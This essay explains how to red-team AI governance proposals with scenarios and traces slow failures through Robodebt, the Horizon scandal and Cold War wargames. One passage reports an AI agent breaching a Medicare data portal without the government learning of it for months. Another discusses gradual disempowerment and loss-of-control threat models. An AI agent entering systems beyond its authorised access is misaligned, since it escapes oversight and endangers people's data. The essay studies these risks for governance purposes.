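# Using scenarios to test AI governance proposals against slow failures

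## What does it mean to red-team a governance proposal with a scenario?

Red-teaming a governance proposal, such as a law, policy, oversight rule or plan, means looking for ways it could fail before anyone adopts it. One way to do this is to write a scenario, a concrete account of how events could unfold, and follow the proposal through it step by step. Armed forces and civil services have tested their plans this way for decades, but applying the method to rules for AI is newer.

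In an invented example, a licensing office buys an AI system that recommends whether to grant or refuse each application, and requires an official to approve every decision. In the first year, an official handles 40 recommendations a day, which leaves twelve minutes for each. Because the system does well and the backlog is long, successive managers raise the daily number. By the fourth year it is 960, which leaves thirty seconds for each. The office is still following its rule, and an auditor would find an approval on every file. But nobody can read a file in thirty seconds, so in practice the system makes the decisions.

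This is a slow failure because the arrangement lost its purpose through many small steps, none of which triggered a response. It happened through incremental authority transfer, in which real decision power passes from people to AI systems while formal responsibility stays where it was. Vendor capture (dependence on a supplier whom the office can no longer check or replace) and information fragmentation (facts split among bodies that each see too little to act) can make a rule ineffective just as quietly. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026), a technical report on how boards approve AI strategies, describes a related hazard in which responsibility drifts between developer, deployer, user and board although nobody reassigned it before deployment.

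### The terms

The same text can serve as a scenario or a forecast. *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, defines a scenario as a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of a possible future. A projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely". The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents its five accounts of AI at the end of the decade as scenarios, so it gives no likelihoods.

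Scenarios and forecasts work together. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk, turned to scenarios partly because forecasters had done badly on AI. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. But a strategy will usually work in some scenarios and fail in others, so somebody still has to forecast which scenarios are likelier.

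The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) describes a red team as a group of people who subject an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions to rigorous analysis and challenge. The team can use any of the methods below. People often confuse a red team with a red cell, which adopts the viewpoint of an adversary or an important stakeholder. In a test of the licensing rule, a red cell might play the software supplier in the year the contract comes up for renewal.

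A policy stress test, which some governments call wind tunnelling, checks how one policy performs in several scenarios. *The Futures Toolkit*, from the UK Government Office for Science, describes a workshop of up to two hours in which small groups take one scenario each, imagine that it is real, and mark every policy as robust, redundant or in need of modification.

Scenario scrutiny starts with a single proposal. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, best known for the forecast *AI 2027*, asks a proposal's supporters to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better, and to see where the story runs into problems. The group distinguishes this from scenario planning, which explores the range of possible futures and prepares for several of them.

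The last two terms describe activities in which people play parts. A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants decide what to do as a scenario unfolds. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, describes the simplest version, in which the scenario stays constant and the group works through a list of problems, and a more advanced one, in which scripted messages change the situation and the players' decisions affect what happens next. The advanced version is close to a wargame, which NATO defines as a representation of conflict or competition in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences. According to NATO's wargaming handbook, an exercise generally checks whether participants follow their training and plans, while a wargame encourages them to use independent judgement and try something else.

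| Method | Held fixed | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The question and its date | The estimate, as evidence arrives |
| Policy stress test | The policy and the set of scenarios | Which scenario the policy meets |
| Scenario scrutiny | The proposal and what it promises | The course of events |
| Basic tabletop exercise | The scenario | The participants' responses |
| Wargame | The opening situation and the rules | The players' decisions and all that follows from them |

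A scenario's omissions also affect the test. The UK Government Office for Science leaves all UK government intervention out of its five AI scenarios so that departments can add their own policies and see the result. If the scenarios had included an alert regulator, departments would have credited the policies they were testing with that regulator's work.

### Testing a rule and testing a model

In AI, "red-teaming" usually means something narrower. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, give a working definition: structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation. With a language model, testers try to draw out wrong or harmful answers. Majumdar and colleagues complain that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking but has narrowed to finding faults in models.

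According to Janssen, AI red teaming tests whether someone can induce a model to produce unsafe outputs, while governance red teaming tests whether oversight structures, controls and accountability mechanisms still function under adversarial conditions.

A good result on one test is weak evidence about the other. A model red team could spend months on the licensing system and correctly find nothing wrong, yet the approval rule would still fail. A more accurate system might even speed up the failure, because an official who has not seen an error in a year has little reason to read the next file closely. Conversely, a model with known faults can be part of an arrangement that reliably catches them.

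Majumdar and colleagues want to extend AI red teaming to a system's whole life, from inception to retirement. At the design stage, their red team would challenge whether the planned oversight mechanisms are sufficient and practical, which is close to testing governance. But this process still starts with a particular proposed system, while a law or procurement rule has to work for systems that nobody has built yet.

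### The basic procedure

The closest precedent is assumption-based planning, a method from US military planning that Dewar describes in *Assumption-Based Planning*. The method has six steps when adapted to a governance proposal and combined with scenario scrutiny.

1. State what the proposal promises. A promise is different from a requirement. The licensing rule requires an approval on each file. It promises that a person with the time and the standing to refuse has looked at the case. Slow failure happens in the gap between the two, and a test that only asks whether people follow the rule will miss it.

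2. List the assumptions. Dewar looks for those that are load-bearing (the plan's success rests on them) and vulnerable (future events could overturn them). That an official has time to read the file is both. The dangerous ones often go unstated. In 1987 Dewar's team noticed that a proposed US military doctrine took for granted a continuing American lead in sophisticated long-range weapons; once the assumption was in the open, the planners changed the doctrine to deal with it. Janssen would also grade the evidence behind each assumption, on a scale that includes "asserted", "contradicted" and "unknown", and write down the observable condition that would make it false.

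3. Write a course of events that strains those assumptions. Planners often buy in scenarios from consultants and then struggle to relate them to their own plans, a problem that Dewar avoids by starting each scenario from a broken assumption. At every step the writer asks the AI Futures Project's double question: what happens next, and is the world in equilibrium? Equilibrium here means that each actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a manager could clear the backlog by raising the quota, and the story has the manager sit still, the writer owes the reader a reason.

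4. Find the breakpoint, the first step at which the proposal no longer yields an accountable response. In the licensing office this is not the day a wrongful refusal reaches the newspapers. It is some ordinary rise in the quota, perhaps from 100 files a day to 150, after which no official could have refused a case on its merits. Reviewers may well disagree about which rise it was. Usually that means the promise in step 1 was too vague.

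5. Amend the proposal. Dewar has three kinds of remedy. A shaping action props an assumption up: a cap on files per official, say. A hedging action prepares for its collapse, for instance by keeping enough trained staff to decide cases without the system. A signpost is an event or threshold which warns that the assumption is giving way, such as a median review time below four minutes. If crossing the threshold obliges a named person to review or act, the signpost is a trigger. Without that obligation the office merely has a statistic.

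6. Test the amendment. Run the same events again and leave them alone: the UK Government Office for Science tells its workshop groups not to change a scenario to make a policy work better. Then look for what the amendment itself takes for granted, because, as Dewar points out, planning creates assumptions of its own. The cap on files assumes a budget for more officials, including in a bad year.

The AI Futures Project gives an example of steps 3 to 5 from its own drafting. Its writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either country reached a certain level of capability. When they wrote the scene, they saw that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, and that much of this technology did not exist. So earlier in the story they added a crash programme to develop it, and their view of what governments should do first changed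 too.

One scenario that ends well is a weak test, as the same group concedes. It compares the exercise to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid. A client can reasonably insist on seeing a blueprint and may still turn the builder down. So the amended proposal is then tested against other scenarios. A complex policy may need several rounds, and the UK Government Office for Science calls a single stress-testing workshop "a rough and ready process".

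The choice of tester also matters because people grow defensive about policies they favour. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet lists confirmation bias as a limitation of wind tunnelling. Janssen's remedy is to have the red team report to an independent committee. The strategy's owner cannot narrow the scope, and managers may correct factual errors but may not soften findings. If managers refuse access to a document, the red team records the refusal in its report as a finding.

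Little measurement supports any of this. Dewar admits that the surprises a method has prevented are hard to count, and argues instead from cases where it exposed assumptions the planners had overlooked. No one has yet tested Janssen's model empirically.

### Why a slow failure needs a different test

Most ready-made exercise formats begin after something has gone wrong. FEMA's basic tabletop opens with a description of an emergency, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) reproduces a NATO definition in which an exercise scenario is the background story to the current "crisis or conflict". Participants who hear such an opening know they are expected to respond, so the exercise tests how well they do it. It can't test whether anyone would respond to a slow failure, because participants have already been told there is an emergency.

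The scenario therefore has to span years. One quarter's rise in the quota does no visible harm, and the people who remember why the rule exists eventually leave. Dewar describes how assumptions that planners once stated openly become part of standard procedures and office culture until nobody thinks to question them. The manager in year four may never have heard that the rule was meant to ensure twelve minutes per file.

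Each step in the scenario also has to seem reasonable to the person taking it, given what they know at the time. If the scenario depends on a negligent manager, the proposal's defenders can fairly reply that a better manager would fix the problem. The scenario is a strong test when the proposal's promise fails even though competent people do their jobs properly.

The facilitator doesn't tell participants that a crisis has begun, but hands out routine papers such as a budget, a staffing request, and an audit with no adverse findings. This only partly hides the slow failure, because participants who play through four years in an afternoon can see a trend more easily than real staff could, and they know they were invited for a reason. If they still miss the failure, that is fairly strong evidence against the proposal, but the result is harder to interpret if they catch it.

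A standard policy stress test has a different weakness, because it tests the policy only in a world that has already changed. In "Transformation Economy", one of the UK Government Office for Science's five scenarios, AI has pushed people "out of the loop" for most tasks by 2030. One workshop group could judge the licensing rule redundant in that world, while another might judge it robust because officials still sign every file. Neither verdict identifies the year in which the approvals became a formality, or who could have acted on it then. Answering those questions requires a scenario that describes the years leading up to 2030.

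## How does AI governance fail slowly?

Anyone writing a scenario about those years needs to explain how an arrangement decays while people are watching it. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, the crisis researchers Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) call the general pattern a creeping crisis. They define it as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and across places, produces smaller warning events, draws attention that comes and goes, and never gets a sufficient response from the authorities. Their examples include COVID-19, which was spreading when they published in April 2020, antibiotic resistance, climate change, and the accumulation of personal data by companies and governments.

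This definition depends on how much damage the threat could do and how much attention it gets. An earthquake raises both at once. In a creeping crisis, the potential damage grows while attention stays low or comes and goes. Boin and colleagues point out that when authorities deal effectively with an early symptom, interest in the underlying threat may fade. In the invented licensing office, an applicant might win an appeal against an absurd refusal. The office would then apologise, correct the file and close the matter, but leave the quota at 960.

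The concept of a creeping crisis is loose enough to cover refugee movements, organised crime and pandemics, and almost any neglected problem looks like one in hindsight. It also describes a pattern without explaining why AI in government would produce it.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) proposes a cause of slow failure. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures currently give people a fair amount of what they want. The paper attributes this partly to deliberate action, such as voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy, and partly to the fact that these systems cannot run without human work and thought. This dependence is easier to overlook because it has always existed. A government funded by taxes has a reason to keep its taxpayers educated and productive. Soldiers can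 refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a clerk can use discretion when applying a harsh rule.

AI weakens a government's need for its citizens. If machines do most of the work, a government can fund itself by taxing AI profits, police its streets with automated systems and run its offices with few clerks. Citizens' deliberate controls over government weaken too, since a strike is no threat if nobody needs the workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income and have less need to listen to their citizens because they depend less on their taxes. The comparison is imperfect, because even an oil state needs people to staff its ministries and army.

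Other pressures then make the drift worse. Where a market or a government already rewards conduct that harms people, AI systems may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Problems also spread from one part of society to another, as when a company turns profits into political influence and uses that influence to make more profit. Even a remedy can spread them. If the state supports citizens who have lost their wages, they come to depend on the state just as the state comes to depend less on them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose any meaningful ability to command resources or influence outcomes, which they consider an existential catastrophe.

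This can happen without anyone plotting it or any AI system seeking power. Firms and states adopt AI because their rivals do, and those who hold back lose ground. But the evidence is mostly analogy. By the paper's own figures, labour's share of US output stayed near 60% for over a century, through every earlier wave of automation. The argument depends on AI replacing people across nearly all mental work, which has no precedent.

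Many rules work partly because the people who carry them out can notice that something is wrong, complain or refuse. Automating their work removes this safeguard, which nobody wrote into the rule. Someone can test a single rule for this failure without making a claim about the fate of civilisation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under that definition, people can lose control of things they care about without any AI gaining control, and the AI involved can be far below superintelligence.

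### Incremental authority transfer

The economic theory of rubber-stamping long predates officials' use of AI systems. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The superior can always overrule the subordinate, but gains from doing so only when well informed. A superior who has learned nothing does better to accept the subordinate's proposal than to pick a project at random. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

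The superior's expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the value to the superior of the best project, E is the probability that the superior becomes informed, e is the probability that the subordinate does, and g(E) is the cost of the superior's effort. The parameter α measures how well their interests agree: the subordinate's favourite project is worth α·B to the superior on average. Differentiating with respect to E gives the value of a little more checking, which is B(1 − α·e).

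As the subordinate improves, the superior gains less from checking. Extra checking is worth 0.58 of B when e is 0.6 and α is 0.7, but only about a tenth of B when both are 0.95. Checking still takes as much effort as before, so a sensible superior does less of it. Overload also reduces checking, because a superior with more decisions to supervise finds it harder to look into each one. In the licensing office, the system gets better and the quota rises, so an official may check less without being lazy.

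In Aghion and Tirole's model, rubber-stamping is a rational choice rather than a failure. The superior benefits from it, partly because subordinates who expect to get their way put more effort into finding good projects. This reasoning is less secure for public decisions, for two reasons. First, B, the office's own benefit, may not include the harm to a wrongly refused applicant. Second, the model fixes α, the degree to which the two sides' interests match, but a software update can change how closely an AI system's recommendations match what the office wants, and an office that has stopped checking them has no way to find out.

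Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used tax records to claim back welfare payments, is the best-documented public case of officials ceasing to take part in a decision. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the royal commission's overview of the scheme's history. For years before the scheme, the Department of Human Services had compared recipients' declared income with employers' tax returns. Compliance officers reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies, about 20,000 a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department raised debts only after these checks.

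In 2015 the government adopted a plan to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the department would spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and treat the result as fortnightly income. The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, so someone who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could appear to have been overpaid. After a small release, the online system went into full operation in September 2016 and sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through it, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts in this phase.

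The breakpoint arguably came earlier, in a 2015 version that still used staff, so an observer watching only for a computer to replace a person would have identified it a year late. In that version, officers could raise a debt from the tax data alone if a recipient didn't reply. They no longer had to establish that the recipient owed anything. Only about 40% of people made contact in the pilots, so the department could have worked out that most cases would be decided without a reply.

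Robodebt fits incremental authority transfer imperfectly. Formal responsibility stayed with the department throughout, and the scheme changed in stages. Services Australia, the department's successor, lists four names for the scheme between 2015 and 2019. But the largest step was a single budget decision, and the people behind it wanted to minimise human involvement because the savings depended on it. The technology also wasn't AI in the current sense. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the commission described a set of business rules that could not depart from predefined actions. A modern system would cope better with irregular earnings, but its mistakes would be harder to recognise as a pattern.

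Smaller, less deliberate steps are easy to find elsewhere. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay from December 2025, describes how AI is gradually changing the US government. A fifth of state legislative staff reported using AI by the end of 2024, and judges in several countries have used it to help interpret the law. A judge may have no duty to disclose this, so court records might not show it if real authority moved from a judge to a model over several years.

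### Vendor capture

A public body can also lose the ability to act because it depends on a supplier. Suppose the licensing office's contract comes up for renewal after six years. Its files are in the supplier's format, its staff know how to use only the supplier's software, and the tax office has connected its own systems to that software. All of this adds to the cost of switching suppliers, which rises each year even if the contract price doesn't.

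The office loses skill less visibly. When experienced officers retire, it has no reason to train replacements for work the system now does. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for a more general version of this, in which people and firms stop building abilities they expect machines to take over and so make the takeover more likely. After enough retirements, the office can no longer write a specification for a rival product or tell a good bid from a bad one.

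The supplier may also hold the evidence. If the error logs, test results and records of past updates are all on the supplier's computers, the office has to ask the supplier whether the product works. Even an honest supplier may not have looked for the faults that matter most to the public.

Vendor capture differs from regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees through lobbying, a shared outlook or the hope of a later job. Staff in a vendor-captured body may dislike the supplier and still renew the contract. Conflict-of-interest rules, a normal defence against regulatory capture, would not help them. They need a right to export their data, direct access to the logs, and some colleagues who can still do the work by hand.

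The Horizon scandal in the United Kingdom shows the harm that can result when one party controls the evidence. Fujitsu supplied the Horizon accounting system to the Post Office for its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, and that the public inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result. In December 2019 the High Court, in its *Horizon Issues* judgment, found that software faults could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Accused subpostmasters could see the missing sum on a screen, but Fujitsu held the records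 that might have explained it.

The Post Office has also been slow to leave Horizon. In June 2026, six and a half years after that judgment, Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026) reported that part of the contract to replace it was still unsigned.

The Post Office's dependence on Fujitsu helps to explain why the evidence was hard to get, but not why the Post Office went on defending Horizon when it knew about faults. TechMarketView's *Post Office and Fujitsu knew about Horizon’s “bugs, errors and defects”* (2025) quotes the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, on "wholly unacceptable behaviour" by individuals at both organisations. The inquiry has yet to publish its account of how far ignorance, dependence and concealment each contributed. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) wrote in July that the five remaining volumes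 of the report, which cover the events in sequence, were some months from completion.

In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, raised the question of who controls a model after a government starts using it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on September 25. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In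 August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The Pentagon's dispute with its supplier is poor evidence that vendor capture happens, because the Pentagon objected openly and moved against the supplier, which a captured agency could not easily do. The dispute is still useful to scenario writers because it shows a conflict within the usual remedy. A supplier's power to refuse certain uses makes the agency dependent on it, but may also protect the people on whom the agency might use the system. A procurement rule that gives the agency complete control of the model removes both the dependence and any such protection.

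### Information fragmentation

In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the sociologist Barry Turner gave the classic account of how organisations miss a developing disaster. He described an incubation period in which events that contradict the accepted view of the hazards pile up, unnoticed or misunderstood. Often all the warning signs are available, but they are spread among people who each see the problem differently. Boin and colleagues recount that Turner suspected lax organisational cultures let this happen, while the later sociologist Charles Perrow put more weight on complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another. The difference matters for writing scenarios because a more alert staff might catch the failure if Turner is right, but even excellent staff could miss it if Perrow is.

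Robodebt left an unusually complete record of who knew what. The royal commission's overview shows that the central flaw, using averaged income as proof of a debt, came to light repeatedly.

| When | Who had the information | What they had | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services | Advice that averaging might be inconsistent with the law | A later budget proposal omitted averaging and said that no new law was necessary |
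| 2015 | Department of Human Services | Pilots in which about 40% of people made contact | The full launch went ahead without a proper evaluation |
| During the scheme | Members of the appeals tribunal | Rulings that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The department corrected the individual cases and ignored the reasoning |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm | Draft advice that the law did not permit the practice | The Department of Social Services never had the advice finalised or acted on it |
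| March 2019 | Australian Government Solicitor lawyers | Advice that averaging could not establish the debt in a court case | The department recalculated that debt to nil and sought more advice |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General | Advice that averaged data needed further evidence | The government settled a second case and ended the practice in November |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in early 2017. The Department of Social Services first supplied a new, favourable legal opinion and left out the one from 2014. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over with an explanation that the commission found untrue. Working from only part of the facts, the Ombudsman reported that April that the system's rules accurately captured the legal requirements. Ministers cited the report against critics for the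 next two years, so the investigation did more harm than if it had never happened.

During the Robodebt scheme, the tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings, so later applicants could not use earlier wins. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-level decisions. It also recommended that the two agencies involved disclose legal advice to each other when their work overlaps, that departments have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman, and that a body monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle.

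Better channels for sharing information would not have been enough, because officials kept some of it scattered. The commission found dishonesty and collusion to keep the scheme's legal weakness from coming to light. Turner's account of incubation mostly involves people who fail to notice problems. A scenario with only such people would be too easy a test of a reporting rule, because it would assume that everyone reports truthfully.

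In June 2026, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) from the US company OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

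The three-month delay is the part of this case that bears on slow failure. The breach itself was sudden, and ordinary incident plans cover it. The case doesn't show authority drifting to a machine or an agency locked in to a supplier. But if a minister had asked in July whether an AI agent had got into the portal, a truthful official would have said that the department didn't know of any such breach. Such a delay can arise because a company detects the problem late or discloses it late, and a legal duty to report promptly only helps with late disclosure. Monitoring the portal itself would have addressed both.

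### How the mechanisms feed one another

Chin and colleagues break control into a loop with three functions: sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, and intervening. Fragmentation impairs a body's sensing, authority transfer takes over its decisions, and vendor capture makes it hard to intervene. The match is rough, but it suggests why a body with one of these problems tends to develop the others.

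In the licensing office, officials who have thirty seconds per file stop learning how cases go wrong. After a few years they can't judge the system, so the office relies on the supplier's reports of its accuracy. Those reports count the errors that appeals reveal. Few applicants appeal, because the refusal letters give reasons that the system wrote and no official can explain. With so few recorded errors, a manager who wants to restore proper review has no evidence to justify the extra cost, and the quota rises again.

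Fixing a problem in one place can move it to another, much as Kulveit and colleagues describe for whole societies. Suppose the office responds to worries about rubber-stamping by buying a monitoring tool that flags suspicious approvals. If it buys the tool from the same supplier, it reduces its authority problem but becomes more dependent on that supplier. If it hires outside consultants, it adds another body that has only part of the information. The Australian government hired PricewaterhouseCoopers to help improve Robodebt, but never took receipt of the critical report the consultants prepared.

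None of these cases shows all three mechanisms at full strength, but each shows two working together. In Robodebt, unpublished rulings kept an automated process going, though vendor dependence played little part in the commission's account. In Horizon, the supplier's control of the records kept faults hidden from the people accused, though humans decided to prosecute, wrongly treating the machine's output as proof. It is reasonable to infer that all three mechanisms will reinforce one another in a single arrangement. A scenario can make this concrete but can't confirm it.

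### Objections

Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument often reply that a slow problem leaves time to fix it. If an AI system seized power suddenly, or a small group used AI to stage a coup, a response might come too late. But people can study a gradual loss of influence while it happens, with help from better AI, and more of them will want to stop it as their losses grow. On this view, preparing now wastes effort that people could use better later, when they know more.

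Boin and colleagues argue that the time a creeping crisis allows helps only if somebody uses it, and Robodebt supports them. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. The case also partly supports the critics, because the government did stop, repaid $746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. It changed course because two people took it to the Federal Court, whose judgment the department could not quietly set aside as it had the tribunal's. So slow failures can be corrected when some outside body keeps the power to compel an answer and the means to understand the case. Scenarios should test whether such a body would still exist, and still be competent, after ten years of the same decay. Writing a trigger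 into the proposal at the start is one way to avoid relying on luck.

Another objection is that handing decisions to AI may improve them. Human officials are slow, inconsistent and sometimes prejudiced. Critics argue that if an AI system is reliable and pursues the right aims, it would be a mistake to keep people in charge of decisions the system makes better. In Aghion and Tirole's model, delegation often benefits the superior, which gives this argument some support. According to the essay on Schneier on Security, AI can also make officials stronger, because a legislator with a trustworthy drafting tool need not depend on a lobbyist to write a bill.

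All of this can be true, and the licensing rule still fails to do what it was meant to do. If the system decides better than people do, the office can say so, stop pretending that people approve its decisions, and protect applicants in some other way, perhaps with random audits and a proper appeal to a human. The transfer of decisions to the system is a governance failure because nobody chose it and nobody could tell if the system got worse. A good test should therefore leave open a recommendation to delegate more, which treating every loss of human involvement as a breakpoint would rule out in advance.

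The most serious dispute is about which danger deserves attention. Many critics accept that AI could strip most people of influence but doubt that it would strip everyone. They argue that if people own the machines, people will receive the income from them, and that the heads of the leading states and companies would keep their positions. Truthful AI advisers would warn these leaders if they were going to lose power, and there are few enough leaders to agree on how to prevent it. One critic guesses that if developers solve alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend), the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. On this view, slow drift matters mainly because it could lead to one of those two dangers.

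Kulveit and colleagues answer that aligning individual systems isn't sufficient, because each system can do what its user asks while competition pushes society in a direction that nobody wants. The two sides disagree mainly about how strong that competition would be compared with the self-interest of the people at the top, and neither has measured it. The disagreement matters much less to someone testing a rule, because an oversight office that approves everything in thirty seconds would stop neither a misaligned system nor a minister who wants to use the system against opponents. It does affect who appears in the scenario. A writer worried about concentrated power will include someone who benefits from the decay and helps it along, as officials did in Robodebt, while one who follows Kulveit and colleagues will try to write the scenario without such a person.

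Some critics also say the argument is too abstract to assess. They ask for a concrete story, even a caricature, in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. They want it to explain how shareholders lost their purchasing power and why no politician won an election by promising to reverse the process.

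## What did earlier scenario exercises find, and were they heeded?

American strategists in the 1950s needed concrete stories as much as today's critics of gradual disempowerment do. No two nuclear powers had ever fought each other, so the strategists had to invent battles to study. The best known of them, Herman Kahn, worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force. According to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*, his *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) treated nuclear strategy as an application of game theory and promoted deterrence, including the ability to strike back after an attack. Kahn had left RAND to co-found the Hudson Institute by the time his *Thinking About the Unthinkable* appeared in 1962.

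Planners got the word "scenario" from the film business. Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024) credits Leo Rosten, a screenwriter who also did work for RAND, with giving colleagues the term, which was a slightly dated Hollywood word for the outline of a proposed film. According to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, Kahn believed that people with the right tools could plan better for the future, though he did not believe anyone could predict it.

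### RAND's two Cold War games

Other people at RAND turned such stories into games. In the mid-1950s, two of its divisions built rival simulations of world politics, both called the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study of RAND's archives, compares them.

The mathematicians wanted a game that could test a strategy scientifically, which meant fixed rules and quantities. Over two weeks, their players managed nineteen countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities. A first strike with hydrogen bombs always destroyed 50% of the target's capital and 30% of its population and forces. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, thought of a player as "something like an analogue computer" that received stimuli and returned decisions. In one round, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and the player who ran an invented Middle East then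 occupied them both.

RAND's social scientists thought this was ridiculous and built their own version, in which players drew on what they knew of each country's history and politics. No player ever used a nuclear weapon. One of the social scientists, W. P. Davison, wrote that players acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious once they had to carry them out.

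*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to realism, which made players feel the weight of their decisions. That is plausible, but the games also differed in their rules and their players, and the mathematicians let every player see the others' boards. The social scientists' other complaint is more convincing. They said the mathematicians had hidden human judgement in the numbers instead of removing it from the game. Anyone who writes a scenario about an oversight office does the same thing when they decide, before play starts, how many errors an official will catch.

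The social scientists' format spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the State Department. Two of its designers, Goldhamer and Speier (1959), made only modest claims for it in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*. They valued such games for teaching, for trying out strategies before they are tested in real events, and for finding questions that need research.

RAND staff played another game six times in 1962, with two sides planning their armed forces for the next decade. In RAND's *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games*, Brown and Paxson (1975) compared the results with what the two superpowers had actually built, and attributed much of the difference to unforeseen changes in policy and technology. The game was meant for orientation, not forecasting. It also left out bureaucratic manoeuvring and delay, which are most of what a scenario of slow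 failure has to describe.

### The SIGMA games and Vietnam

Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon ran ten political-military games, called SIGMA, about the growing war in Southeast Asia. The United States was supporting South Vietnam against the Viet Cong, insurgents whom communist North Vietnam supplied and directed. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, argued that the threat of gradually heavier bombing would make the North call off the war, because it would fear for its new industries. The SIGMA games let players explore what the United States would do if the bombing got heavier and the North kept fighting.

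The archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964) describes a game held from 6 to 9 April 1964, with three teams of about fifteen people. According to the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a panel discussion among historians of the Vietnam War, the blue team played the United States and South Vietnam, red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and yellow played China. Each team read the opening situation and wrote down its moves. A control group of experts then decided what the moves had achieved, updated the situation and asked for the next round of moves.

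The blue team bombed North Vietnam, and the red team answered by sending more troops south. *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a CIA history whose author took part in the game, reports that blue ended up having to either widen the war and risk Chinese intervention, as had happened in Korea, or back down and lose credibility.

Most of the players in April were middle-ranking officers and officials. In September the Pentagon tested Rostow's idea again with their superiors, including Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force; and McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser. This game also ended in stalemate. The player acting as president sent Marines to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965 by the game's calendar, ten days before President Johnson sent them on 8 March.

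*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) shows that the findings were much the same throughout the series: bombing would not win the war, a limited war would not stay limited, and public opinion would matter more than the blue team expected. As early as 1962, the red team remarked that it was trying to win, even if that took years, while the blue team seemed to be trying not to lose.

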